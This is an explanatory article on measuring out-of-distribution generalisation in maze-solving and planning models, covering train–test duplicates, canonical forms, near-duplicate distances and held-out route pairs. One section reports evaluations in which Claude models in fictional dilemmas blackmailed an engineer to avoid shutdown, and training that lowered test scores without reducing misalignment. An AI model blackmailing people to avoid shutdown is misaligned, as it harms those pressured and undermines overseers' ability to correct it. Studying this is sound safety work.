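# Controlling for overlap between training and test data when measuring out-of-distribution generalisation in planning and reasoning

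## What a generalisation score assumes about the training data

A machine-learning model learns from a training set of examples, and researchers usually judge it on a separate test set. The model generalises if what it learned from the training set also works on the test set. In planning and reasoning, researchers usually also hope that the model has learned a procedure, such as how to search for a route, that still works when the problems change. A high test score supports that conclusion only if the test problems are unlike the training problems. The two are often similar, and controlling for overlap means finding out how much of the test set was already in the training data and how much that raised the score.

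A *distribution* is a source of problems together with how often it produces each one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes, and then criticises, the usual practice of shuffling one collection at random, training on part of it and testing on the rest. Both parts then come from the same distribution, so the test is *in-distribution*. An *out-of-distribution* test takes its problems from a source that differs in some stated way. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) formally defines a test as out of distribution whenever the joint distribution of X, the problem, and Y, its right answer, differs between training and test. If only the problems change, and the right answer to any given problem stays the same, the shift is a *covariate shift*. Shifts between maze sources are mostly of this kind, because a legal route through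 a given maze is legal wherever the maze came from.

Any difference between the sources satisfies that definition, even one that leaves many test problems in the training set.

### One maze, three faults

Here is a maze small enough to check by eye. S is the start, G is the goal, # is a blocked cell and a dot is an open cell. Each move goes one cell up, down, left or right.

```
S . # #
# . # .
. . . .
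. # . G
```

A map with a start and a goal is one complete problem, or *instance*. One shortest route here takes six moves: right, down, down, right, right, down. On any map, a general method would mark every cell one move from S, then every cell two moves away, and so on until it reached G. But a model can output those six moves without using such a method.

If the training set contains a test maze with its solution, the model only has to recognise the maze and repeat the stored moves. This kind of overlap occurs in published work. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (2025) reports a check on the data behind PlanGPT, a language model that writes plans, in a domain called Visitall, where an agent has to visit the cells of a grid. Of the 6,231 test problems, 1,931 (about 31%) were identical to training problems. All but one of the 2,419 distinct initial states in the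 test set also occurred in training.

Two easier instances on the same map could replace the maze in the training set. One runs from S to the cell in row 3, column 2 (right, down, down), and the other runs from that cell to G (right, right, down). A search for copies of the maze would find nothing, yet its answer is just the two training answers joined end to end. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), a study of language models that write out their reasoning, gives a small example of the distinction. For a model trained on the string A P P L, the test string P A L P is "compositional" because it has the same letters in a new order, while A P P Y counts as out of distribution because it contains a new letter.

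Whether it is a flaw for test problems to contain parts seen in training depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Combining familiar parts is a real skill, and route-finding is well suited to testing it because the shortest path from i to j is the shortest path from i to k followed by the shortest path from k to j, for any k along the way. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds its experiments on that property. Shared parts also do not always help. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) tests a model on medical questions that require chaining several facts. Most of the test questions share at least one fact with some training question, but only 1.0% share a full chain of three. Accuracy was 82.0% on questions with no shared fact and 78.4% on those sharing three. The last group is so small that the gap may well be noise, but there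 is no sign that familiar parts raised the score.

A *shortcut* needs no match in the training data at all. Take the rule "go right if that cell is open, otherwise go down". Followed from S, it produces right, down, down, right, right, down, which is the shortest route. The rule takes no account of where the goal is. It works because G sits in the bottom right corner and no dead end lies in the way, and if every maze in the benchmark is like that, the rule will get a perfect score. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, and one of their examples happens to involve a maze. Rats seemed to be finding their way by subtle colour differences, which was odd given how poor their colour vision is; they turned out to be smelling the paint. (The story is an anecdote from a colleague, not a published experiment.)

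Models that solve mazes by generating a video of the walk have a similar habit. In some of the mazes in *Video Models Reason Early* (2026), a forbidden lake lies between the agent and a nearby goal. The most common failure, at 55%, was to head straight for the goal through the lake, which would be the correct route if nothing were in the way.

Two edits to the example maze separate recall from the rule. The first opens the cell in row 1, column 3, creating a dead end. A model following the rule enters it and gets stuck, while a recited answer still works because the old route is still open. The second edit instead blocks the cell in row 3, column 4. A recited answer then hits a wall, whether the model stored it whole or in two halves, while a model following the rule turns down one column earlier and reaches G. Of the candidates here, only search passes both edits. Deleting duplicates does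 not stop a model from using the rule, so shortcuts need separate tests.

### Shifted is not the same as new

Suppose one generator blocks each of the 14 cells other than S and G with probability 0.2, and a second does so with probability 0.4. The sparse generator averages 2.8 blocked cells per maze and the dense one 5.6. The distributions differ, but either generator can produce any of the 2^14 = 16,384 possible maps. The example maze has five blocked cells and nine open ones, so the sparse generator produces it with probability 0.2^5 × 0.8^9, or about 1 in 23,000. It should appear about four times in a training set of 100,000 sparse mazes. Many of the 16,384 maps have no route from S to G, and a generator that discards those will repeat the others more often. Training on sparse mazes and testing on dense ones is therefore a real out-of-distribution test, but the test set still contains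 mazes that appeared in training.

A source's *support* is the set of instances it can produce. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists four ways the training and test supports can relate: they match exactly, the training support is wider, the test support is wider, or the two partly overlap. All four involve some overlap, so the list omits the case an evaluator of generalisation would most like, in which the supports have nothing in common.

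A shift in frequency alone is still worth testing. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), which studies models that write short programs, distinguishes "density generalization" (the same kinds of program at different frequencies) from "support generalization" (new structures and behaviours). A model trained on one sampling scheme solved 30.5% of problems from that scheme at the first attempt, but only about 10% of problems from two other schemes. A change in frequencies can therefore substantially lower a model's success rate, but testing for this doesn't show how the model handles new material.

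Testing on a wider range of values similarly doesn't guarantee that every test input is out-of-distribution. In *Positional Attention* (2024), models learn to sum and sort lists of numbers from one range and are tested on lists from a range up to ten times as wide. Some test lists will happen to contain only numbers from the training range. According to an appendix, this may be true of up to 43.75% of test lists with two numbers and a doubled range, and up to 0.34% with eight numbers and a tenfold range. These lists are in-distribution in the one respect the test varies, even though they are not copies of training lists.

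In both of those cases, researchers can at least do the calculation. The problem is harder to see when they define "different" by a label. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, set up more than 700 tasks in which the test materials had a feature absent from training, such as a chemical element or a crystal symmetry. When they left out one element at a time, their best-known type of model, a graph neural network, explained over 95% of the variance in 85% of the tasks, and a much simpler tree-based model did so in 68%. Most of the test materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. For example, removing every cubic crystal from the training data leaves slightly distorted crystals that are nearly cubic but have a different label.

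New instances without any shift are even easier to generate. A 10 × 10 grid has 98 cells besides S and G, so there are about 3 × 10^29 possible maps. A second batch from the same generator will almost certainly repeat no maps from the first, but it is still in-distribution because it has the same wall density, typical route length and goal corner. The right-or-down rule will do as well on the second batch as on the first.

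### How overlap enters the score

Let q be the share of test instances that overlap with the training data. Then

observed accuracy = q × accuracy on overlapping instances + (1 − q) × accuracy on new instances.

Suppose 30% of the test mazes are copies of training mazes, and the model solves every copy from memory but only 20% of new mazes. Its observed accuracy is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. The model solves one in five new mazes, but someone who reads "44% on the out-of-distribution test" will think it solves nearly half. The 24-point difference is the *inflation*, which equals the overlapping share q times the gap between accuracy on copies and accuracy on new mazes. It is zero if nothing overlaps or if the model does no better on overlapping instances than on new ones, as seems to be the case with the medical questions.

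The formula is arithmetic, so it holds for any way of dividing a test set in two. Attributing the 24 points to overlap also assumes that the copied mazes would have been as hard as the others if the model had never seen them. This is often false. In the sparse generator, the mazes that recur most have the fewest walls, so they are easy even for a model that has never seen them. Nor can q be worked out from the score alone, because a model that solves 44% of new mazes gets the same score.

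Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) report in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* that 32.5% of 1,000 annotated test questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual search queries, had a paraphrase in the training set. BART, a language model that answered without retrieving any text, scored 26.5% on the whole test. It scored 67.6% on the repeated questions, 10.2% on new questions with familiar answers, and 0.8% on questions whose answers never occurred in training. Repeated questions therefore accounted for about 22 of the 26.5 points (0.325 × 67.6). A program that found the most similar training question and copied its answer scored 26.7%, slightly better than BART.

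The value of q also depends on what the evaluator counts as overlap. For the medical questions, q is over 50% if one shared fact counts, but 1% if a chain of three shared facts is required. To choose between these definitions, the evaluator has to decide what the score is meant to establish.

### What an evaluator might be claiming

"It generalises to new mazes" can mean at least seven things, and each needs its own control.

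| Claim: the model can handle a… | What the evaluator has to rule out |
|---|---|
| new instance | the same map, start and goal in training, including rotated or mirrored versions |
| new map | any training instance on that map, whatever its start and goal |
| new start–goal pair | a training route between the same two places in the same order, including one inside a longer route |
| larger map | a small maze with padding around it |
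| longer route | test mazes whose shortest solutions are no longer than those in training |
| new structure | the same few turns and detours at a new size or in a new place |
| new domain | material from the test domain anywhere in training, pretraining included |

Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) note in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* that padding is a real problem in FrozenLake, a grid maze with holes to avoid.

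Success on new maps does not guarantee success on longer routes. The models that Tong and colleagues trained on shortest paths succeeded more than 90% of the time on maps outside that training, but did far worse on routes longer than any they had trained on, even on the map used in that training. The test maps were also not entirely new to the models, which had earlier trained on random walks over all the maps to learn which places were neighbours. The result therefore supports claims about handling new start–goal pairs and about applying a rule on a map with no solved examples, but it does not show that the models could handle a map they had never met in any form.

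*ViDecide* (2026), a study of planning with video-generating models, also reports results for larger puzzles and new layouts separately, which shows a difference that a single generalisation score would hide. On Sokoban and FlowFree puzzles larger than those in training, one type of model solved 32–51%, and further training on its own videos raised that to 38–74%. On new layouts of block-stacking and Tower of Hanoi puzzles, the same kind of further training slightly lowered the success rate because it introduced visual defects.

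### Overlap in safety tests

The same mistake is more serious when the test is for bad behaviour. Anthropic tested its Claude models by placing them in fictional dilemmas where, for instance, they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also reasoned openly about ethics, it fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not improve results on separate automated audits, which the training data did not resemble.

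Those training dilemmas only had to share the structure of a test dilemma, not copy it, to change the test score without changing the audit results. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone on the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

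Training worked better with conversations that looked unlike the test, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations matched the best result from the test-like data, which had taken 28 times as much text. The resulting model also did better on an older version of the audits.

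## Finding duplicate and near-duplicate maps

The simplest overlap is a test instance that also appears in the training data, possibly in an equivalent form. To find such instances, an evaluator decides which changes leave a problem the same, rewrites every instance so that equivalent versions become identical, and searches for exact matches and then near-matches. Deciding what counts as the same problem and how close is too close takes judgement, but the other steps are routine computing.

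### Deciding what counts as the same problem

Changing a maze's colours doesn't change the problem, but a program that compared image files would count each version as a different maze. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), a benchmark of 110 mazes for models that read images, includes a group that shows the same maze structure in four colour palettes. It also has six pairs of mazes that share a random seed (the number that fixes a generator's random choices), one with traps and one without. The mazes in a pair are similar, but they are different problems if a trap is on the route, because the trap changes the answer.

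Reordering the facts in a description doesn't change the map either. *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes software that writes mazes as pictures or as text. The text format lists the connections between neighbouring cells, in shuffled order by default. The paper's example, a 5 × 5 maze, has 24 connections, which can appear in 24! (about 6 × 10^23) orders, so a search for matching text would miss practically every copy of that maze.

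Rotated and mirrored maps are harder to classify. A quarter turn doesn't change whether a maze has a route or how long the route is, and a search procedure works equally well on both versions. But it does change the moves, so a model that has stored a list of moves can't repeat them. If the claim is that a model can solve new instances, rotated and mirrored copies should count as duplicates. Reporting them separately from exact copies is still useful, because they are weaker evidence that the model could have recited an answer. And if moves take more effort in one direction than in another, as on a slope, turning the map without turning the slope makes a different problem.

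Some parts of an instance have no effect on the answer. In a maze, open cells that can't be reached from the start cannot affect any route, so the evaluator can fill them in before matching. Dead ends don't change the shortest route either, but the right-or-down rule from the previous section can lead into them. If the evaluator removed dead ends, a maze that the rule solves could look identical to one that it fails to solve.

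### Rewriting instances in canonical form

A *canonical form* is one standard way of writing an instance, so that all equivalent versions become identical. A square grid has eight versions under rotation and reflection. A program can write out all eight row by row, sort them alphabetically and keep the one that comes first. For the example maze, with the symbols in the order #, dot, G, S, that is the mirror image:

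```
# # . S
. # . #
. . . .
G . # .
```

The route becomes left, down, down, left, left, down. The other seven versions all reduce to this same form, so a training maze that is the example rotated by 90 degrees will now match it. To also find mazes that share a map regardless of start and goal, an evaluator replaces S and G with dots before choosing the version and keeps the results in a second list.

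To compare large sets, the program converts each canonical form to a *hash*, a short code that is always the same for the same text. It stores the training hashes in a table and looks up each test hash there. With 100,000 training mazes and 1,000 test mazes, this takes 101,000 hashes instead of 100 million comparisons. Two different texts can in principle share a hash, so the program should compare the full texts when two hashes match.

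Interchangeable names are harder to deal with than rotations. Symbolic planning describes a problem as a list of facts about named objects, such as "package 1 is at location 2", and the names are often only labels. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* calculates that if a problem has |O| objects of one type and the model's vocabulary has |V| names for them, the names can be assigned in |V|!/(|V| − |O|)! ways. Eight objects and eight names give 8! = 40,320 versions of one problem, and text matching finds only the version that uses the same names. Ten names would give 1,814,400 versions. Each version can also list its facts in any order, which multiplies the total by the factorial of the number of facts in the initial state and by the factorial of the number in the goal.

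PlanGPT sorts the facts before processing them, which removes differences in order. Sorting doesn't remove differences in names, because renaming package 1 to package 7 moves its facts to another place in the list. For eight objects, a program can try all 40,320 renamings, sort the facts each time and keep the alphabetically first result. For 20 objects there are about 2.4 × 10^18 renamings, too many to try.

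A common way to compare problems whose objects have different names is to describe each object by its role. The program labels every object with its type, then extends each label with the labels of the objects that share a fact with it, and repeats this until another round would not distinguish any more objects. If two problems end up with different collections of labels, they are certainly different. If the collections match, the problems are probably the same, but the program still has to confirm this by finding a renaming of the objects that turns one problem into the other.

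Sometimes knowledge of the task makes these checks unnecessary. In Gripper, a planning domain in which a robot carries balls from one room to another, the balls are interchangeable. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training* trains on every state reachable in a problem, which makes all Gripper problems with the same number of balls equivalent. It therefore keeps one training problem for each of four sizes.

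### Exact copies in published benchmarks

An evaluator should check for duplicate initial states as well as duplicate problems, as PlanGPT's data for the Visitall domain shows. A Visitall problem consists of a goal and an initial state, which specifies the cells, their connections and the agent's position. The overlap check described earlier, from *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning*, found that 31% of the test problems were copies of training problems, but 2,418 of the 2,419 initial states in the test set were also in the training set.

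The identical problems raised PlanGPT's score on the Visitall test by at most 3 points. Its developers reported that it solved 94% of the test, so even if it solved every identical problem, it must have solved about 91% of the others, since (0.94 − 0.31)/0.69 ≈ 0.91. The shared initial states are a bigger difficulty. If an evaluator counts those as overlap, only the problems with the one remaining initial state are left, and they cannot support a claim about new grids.

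The 31% is also a minimum, because a mirrored copy of a grid would not match. Visitall names cells by their coordinates (which could itself give a model a shortcut), so two files use the same names if they describe the same grid in the same position, but mirroring the grid changes the coordinates. The researchers did not check PlanGPT's other domains.

They generated their own problems instead, using different grid sizes for training and testing. Their Visitall training grids had 1, 3, 4, 6, 10, 11, 12, 14 or 16 cells. One test set used grids of 2, 5, 8, 9 and 15 cells, and another used grids of 24 to 121. Renaming, reordering or rotating a problem doesn't change its number of cells, so no test problem can be a copy of a training problem altered in these ways. Separating sizes is an easy way to rule out such copies when the claim being tested allows training and test sizes to differ, although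 a small map can still reappear inside a larger one with padding around it.

*StepGame* (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022) checked two tasks from bAbI, a collection of 20 artificial question-answering tasks, for overlap between training and test data. Each of the two has 10,000 training samples and 1,000 test samples. In task 17, which asks about the relative positions of objects, 23.2% of the test samples also appeared in the training set. For task 19, path finding, the researchers compared only the question and the sentences needed to answer it, and 80.2% of the test samples matched the training data. These figures do not show that task 19 has more copies than task 17, because dropping irrelevant sentences might well have raised the figure for task 17 too.

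Five of the six models in the paper scored between 93.9% and 99.98% on path finding, as one would expect if they had seen most of the essential content. But the sixth, a recurrent relational network, averaged only 49.8% on the same data. A model still has to pick out the relevant sentences from the rest of the story, so a match on those sentences doesn't mean it can recall the answer.

StepGame is the researchers' replacement for these tasks. A StepGame story describes k spatial relations among k + 1 entities, each with a letter for a name, and asks where one entity is relative to another. To audit it, the researchers sorted the sentences of each story and matched story and question together, before adding varied wording or irrelevant sentences. Only 1.09% of the test pairs appeared in training, all of them with k = 1. Among longer stories the overlap was 0%. (Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language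 Models for Downstream Tasks*, repeats the bAbI and StepGame figures; this is the same audit, not a second one.)

The 0% figure depends on treating the letters as fixed names. "A is left of B, B is above C" is the same problem as "P is left of Q, Q is above R". The paper's formula gives 23,961,600 possible samples for k = 2. There are 26 × 25 × 24 = 15,600 ways to assign letters to three entities, so treating the letters as interchangeable leaves 1,536 problems, and ignoring the order of the two sentences leaves 768. The training set has 10,000 samples with k = 2. If the generator draws them at random, they will include practically all 768 problems, and nearly every two-relation test problem will be a renamed training problem. By the same calculation, about a third of test problems for k = 3 and 1.5% for k = 4 will be renamed training problems.

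StepGame therefore prevents a model from relying on memorised copies of whole stories of two or more relations, but the same short structures can still recur under other letters. Models did much worse on StepGame than on bAbI (the best one fell from 99.9% to 53.0% on average for k = 1 to 5). This drop can't be attributed to the removal of copies alone, because StepGame also has more kinds of relation, more varied wording and irrelevant sentences in the test stories.

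Some maze studies report similar checks. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021), which trains neural networks on randomly generated mazes, reports that fewer than 0.5% of the mazes in each training set were duplicates and that the training and test sets did not overlap. *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026) uses boards as small as 3 × 3, where repeats are a much greater risk. Its examples come from random walks, so a single maze can yield many of them. The dataset therefore uses different source mazes for training and validation, and no validation example has exactly the same layout as a training example. This does not rule out mirrored layouts, which are also worth checking for on a 3 × 3 board.

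### How many copies to expect by chance

A generator can produce many copies without anyone reusing data. Take a 3 × 3 map with a start, a goal and some holes to avoid. The start can go in any of nine cells and the goal in any of the other eight, which makes 72 placements. Each of the remaining seven cells is either a hole or open, which makes 2^7 = 128 hole patterns and 72 × 128 = 9,216 possible maps. A training set of 100 maps covers at most 1.1% of these, but the share of test maps that are copies can be higher if the generator produces some maps more often than others.

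That would be right if all the instances were equally likely. But if each cell is a hole with probability 0.1, maps with few holes are far more common than the others. An instance with h holes has probability

p = (1/72) × 0.1^h × 0.9^(7 − h).

If an instance is drawn with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once among 100 random training maps is 1 − (1 − p)^100. Multiplying this by p and summing over all 9,216 instances gives the expected share of test maps that are copies of training maps.

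Nearly half of all random maps (48%) have no holes, and only 72 such maps exist. The training set will contain about 35 of the 72, or 49%, so copies of hole-free training maps make up 0.48 × 0.49 ≈ 23% of the test set. Another 37% of random maps have one hole. There are 504 possible one-hole maps, and the training set contains about 7% of them, which adds 2.6 percentage points. Maps with more holes add about 0.1 points. In total, about 26% of random test maps are exact copies of training maps. If rotations and reflections also count as copies, the share is about 64%.

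The estimate includes unsolvable maps, where holes block every path from the start to the goal. A generator that discarded those maps would produce hole-free maps more often, and the share of copies would be slightly higher.

The share falls quickly as maps grow. The table assumes 100 random training maps of each size and the same hole probability.

| Map size | Possible instances | Exact copies in test set | Including rotated and mirrored copies |
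|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 9,216 | 26% | 64% |
| 4 × 4 | 3.9 million | 2.5% | 15% |
| 5 × 5 | 5.0 billion | 0.17% | 1.3% |
| 6 × 6 | 2.2 × 10^13 | 0.009% | 0.07% |

These settings resemble those of Neuhaus and colleagues, whose FrozenLake training maps included 100 of size 3 × 3 and 200, 300 and 400 of the three larger sizes. Those larger counts would raise the shares of exact copies at those sizes to 4.8%, 0.5% and 0.04%. But their training maps came from an earlier dataset, and they used the hole probability of 0.1 to generate their out-of-distribution maps, so the table illustrates the risk and doesn't measure the overlap in their data.

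The fine-tuned models solved 89–100% of the 3 × 3 test maps and 52–95% of the 6 × 6 ones. Small maps are easier, but they are also more likely to be copies of training maps, so either factor could explain the difference. If 26% of the 3 × 3 test maps were copies and the weakest model solved all of them, it would still have solved 85% of the others. Exact copies would then have added only about 4 points to its score, much less than the gap between the two sizes.

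How rare duplicates are also depends on map size. Ivanitskiy and colleagues write that their software hardly ever generates exact duplicates, even in large datasets, which is plausible for mazes of a reasonable size. But the sample code in their paper generates 32 mazes on a 3 × 3 grid, using a method that joins all the cells without loops, and only 192 such mazes exist. Of the 496 possible pairs among 32 mazes, on average at least 2.6 will have identical walls. Few of those pairs will also have the same start and goal, which is another reason to keep separate lists for maps and for whole instances.

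An estimate like this can also help check an audit. StepGame has 10,400 possible samples with k = 1, and 10,000 random training samples would cover about 62% of them. If the test set is spread evenly over ten values of k, at least 6% of it should match the training data, but the reported overlap is 1.09%. Smaller sets or a stricter definition of a match could explain the difference. When an audit finds far fewer copies than expected by chance, the evaluator should check the matching code before trusting the result.

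### Measuring how close two maps are

Removing exact copies can leave, or even create, mazes that differ from a training maze by a single cell. *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (2025) describes how researchers built several datasets for models that reason with images. For mazes of sizes 3 to 6, they removed repeated paths to prevent leakage between the training and development sets. For a task in which an agent installs a printer, they altered any layout that had already appeared, with a 40% chance of moving the printer or the table and a 20% chance of removing one of them. They then ran the old actions in the new layout to see what happened. This removes exact repeats but can leave two layouts that differ by one object. Whether these count as near-duplicates depends on whether the change alters the outcome.

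The simplest way to compare two grid maps of the same size is to count the cells that differ. This count is a *Hamming distance*, the number of positions at which two lists of equal length differ. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' software has one filter that removes exact duplicates and another that uses Hamming distance to remove similar mazes. The software stores each maze as a list of yes-or-no entries, one for each possible connection downwards or to the right, so a program can count differing connections instead of differing cells.

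Connections matter because changing one cell can affect several of them. The example maze has 11 connections between open cells, and its route can end by going right then down, or down then right. The next table shows three different changes to the maze, each to a single cell.

| Change to the example maze | Cells that differ | Connections that differ | Share of connections in common | Effect on the route |
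|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open row 1, column 3 | 1 | 1 | 11 of 12 | none |
| Block row 3, column 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 of 11 | one of the two shortest routes is lost |
| Block row 2, column 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 of 11 | no route remains |

All three mazes are equally close to the original by cell count, but the maze with no route is closer by shared connections than the one that still has a shortest route. Neither measure accounts for where the route runs, so an evaluator should compare the solutions as well as the maps.

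Canonical forms are unreliable for finding near-duplicates, because a small change to a maze can alter which of its eight versions comes first. For example, opening the cell in row 1, column 3 changes only one cell of the original maze, but the canonical forms before and after the change differ in seven cells. A search for near-duplicates should therefore compare the test map with all eight versions of each training map and keep the smallest distance.

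Counting differing cells also fails when a layout has moved. If everything shifts one column to the right, many cells differ although the corridors are the same. *Graph edit distance* avoids this by treating the map as a network and counting the fewest additions, deletions and relabellings of cells or connections that turn one network into the other. However, a straight corridor and a winding one of equal length are the same network, so the evaluator should label each connection with its direction if the model has to output directions. Exact graph edit distance is also very slow to compute on large maps, so it is best to shortlist likely matches with a faster measure and calculate the edit distance only for those.

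For maps of real places, physical distance is a better measure than any of these. Two recordings made 20 metres apart on the same street (common in self-driving car data) can show the same junction without sharing a single pixel.

### Choosing a threshold

Whatever the distance measure, the evaluator has to choose a threshold for counting two maps as near-duplicates, and no single threshold works for all generators. In 10 × 10 maps with the start and goal in fixed corners, 98 cells can differ. If each of these is a hole with probability 0.1, two unrelated maps disagree at any given cell with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, or in about 18 cells on average. In a training set of 100,000 such maps, a test map will on average have about four unrelated maps within four cells of it, mostly because sparse maps share so much open space. With a hole probability of 0.4, unrelated maps differ in about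 47 cells on average, and a match within even ten cells is extremely unlikely to occur by chance.

The practical method is to find the closest training map for each test map, sort the test maps by that distance, and look at a sample of pairs from each distance with their solutions drawn in. At the smallest distances, most pairs will be the same maze with a trivial change. At larger distances, the pairs will have little in common except open space. The evaluator should set the threshold for near-duplicates at the distance where pairs stop looking like versions of one problem, and should do this before seeing the model's scores on either side of it.

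A more objective check for mazes is to run the training map's route on the test map. The stored route for the example maze still works after a cell opens in row 1, but it hits a wall after either of the other changes. This check resembles the program in Lewis and colleagues' study that copied the answer to the most similar training question. On sparse maps many routes succeed by luck, so the evaluator also needs to test routes from randomly chosen training maps with the same start and goal. If routes from the closest maps succeed 90% of the time and the random ones 30%, copying from a match at that distance gives a model an advantage. The advantage disappears once the two rates are equal.

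A threshold that is too tight leaves near-duplicates in the part of the test set treated as new, so the score there remains inflated. One that is too loose removes good test maps, which makes the score less precise. Neuhaus and colleagues used 200 test maps for each larger size. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error, which measures the uncertainty from the choice of test maps, is about 3.5 percentage points. It would be about 8 points if a loose threshold left only 40 maps.

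A loose threshold also leaves a harder set of maps, because maps with few holes are close to many others and are removed first. As with exact copies, the evaluator could mistake the resulting drop in score for the effect of removing overlap. Comparing the number of holes and the route lengths before and after the removal will show whether the remaining maps are harder.

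## Holding out start–goal pairs and the routes between them

When a study tests whether a model can handle new start–goal pairs on a map it was trained on, the training and test sets share that map on purpose, so searching for duplicate maps doesn't help. The obvious control is to keep some pairs out of training, but the route between a held-out pair may still appear in the training data as part of a longer route. For example, a training route from A to D that runs through B and then C contains the route from B to C.

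### Counting the pairs inside a route

Suppose the training set contains the six-move route through the example maze (right, down, down, right, right, down). The evaluator then asks for a route from the cell in row 1, column 2 to the cell in row 3, column 3. No training instance has that start and goal, but the answer (down, down, right) matches moves two to four of the stored route. It must also be a shortest route, because a quicker way between the two cells would shorten the six-move route, which is already as short as possible.

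A route of L moves visits L + 1 cells. Any of them can be the start and any later one the goal, so the route contains L(L + 1)/2 forward pairs, or 210 for a route of 20 moves. The maze's 11 open cells allow 110 ordered start–goal pairs, and the example route alone gives a path for 21 of them, or 19%.

A map of 2,000 cells has 2,000 × 1,999, or about 4 million, ordered pairs. A training set of 1,000 routes uses 0.025% of them as start–goal pairs, so almost any random test pair will look new. But a route of 20 moves also contains a path from each of its 21 cells to every later one, which gives 210 pairs. If every route is that long, the training set contains up to 210,000 pairs, or about 5% of the total. This rises to about 10% for a model that can also run a route backwards, taking the opposite moves in the opposite order. Both percentages are upper limits, because routes that share a corridor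 contain some of the same pairs.

Most of the contained pairs are close together. An open 50 × 40 map has 35,580 ordered pairs five moves apart, and the 1,000 routes could contain up to 16,000 of them (45%). Of the 93,320 pairs 20 moves apart, the routes contain at most 1,000 (1%). A model could therefore answer much of a test made of short routes from memory, even though the average share of pairs contained across the whole map is 5%.

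A program can easily find these pairs by listing every forward pair in every training route and looking up each test pair in the list, as it does for duplicate maps.

### Whether contained routes help

How much a model gains from a contained route depends partly on how the model was trained. *Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) studies methods that take a position and a move from a recorded route, pick a random later position on the same route as the goal, and train the model to make that move. This makes all 210 contained pairs explicit training examples. A language model that reads each route once, with its start and goal written at the front, gets only one explicit pair per route.

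In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) analyse this second situation. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on written routes through a set of linked nodes. They show that training a simplified transformer builds up two tables. One records which nodes are neighbours, and the other records which nodes lie on a training route to a given goal. The model then moves to a neighbour that the second table lists for that goal. If no training route to C passes through a node, training lowers the second table's entry for that node and C, even when joining two training routes would lead from the node to C. By this account, a 20-move route from A to D mainly helps with questions whose goal is D, which are only 20 of the 210.

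Test pairs can then be sorted by how nearly the training routes cover them. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, did this on random networks of 100 nodes with one-way links. They trained on 10% of the connected pairs plus every single link, and tested on the other pairs. A small transformer trained in the ordinary way, to predict one step at a time, gave these results:

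| Test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A training route to the same goal passes through the start | 92.6% |
| One step from the start leads to such a route | 86.6% |
| Two steps lead to such a route | 63.8% |
| All remaining pairs | 30.8% |
| Whole test | 89.3% |

None of these test pairs appeared in training, so someone who saw only the overall figure in the last row would conclude that the model handles new pairs well. That figure is so close to the top one that the two hardest groups can make up no more than about 12% of the test. It is also a poor measure of progress on the hardest pairs. Training the model to predict several steps ahead raised accuracy in the hardest group by nearly 15 points but raised the overall score by less than 2. Pairs that few training routes come near may also be harder for other reasons, so coverage may not explain the whole gap between the groups.

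A model can also succeed without such help. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, used a star-shaped network with many separate branches of equal length. Their model learned every link and the full routes to some of the branch tips, and was tested on routes to the other tips. The branches meet only at the centre, so the training data contained no stretch of a test route longer than one link. The model found the routes even on very large networks. Its internal arrangement of the nodes reflected how many links apart they were, although no training example gave those distances. So the limit that Wang and colleagues describe doesn't apply to every network and training set.

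This also suggests that an evaluator needn't worry about single steps shared between training and test routes. Some must be shared if the model learns the map only from training, and learning every link falls far short of learning a route. However, Noroozizadeh and colleagues found it important to train on each link in both directions, because language models often fail to infer a relation in reverse. A reversed training route may therefore help a model less than assumed in the 10% figure.

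### From held-out pairs to held-out maps

An evaluator testing the route from B to C can choose among several controls, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| What the evaluator keeps out of training | What could still supply the answer |
|---|---|
| The ordered pair B to C | The route from C to B, or a longer route through both |
| The pair in both directions | A longer route through both |
| Every route that contains both B and C | Two or more training routes that join up |
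| In addition, every route that starts or ends at B or C | Routes that pass through B or C on the way elsewhere |
| The whole map | Habits that suit both maps, or earlier training on the test map |

Holding out ordered pairs is common. For example, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) divides all the connected pairs of one network into a training set and a test set. This split is enough to show that the model isn't repeating a whole training instance.

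If the evaluator holds out endpoint cells B and C only by stopping them from being starts or goals, a training route from A to D can still run through both. The table therefore adds this control to the previous one. Removing every route that touches B or C would be stricter, but it may make the test impossible, because if the prompt doesn't show the map, the model has no way of knowing where B and C are.

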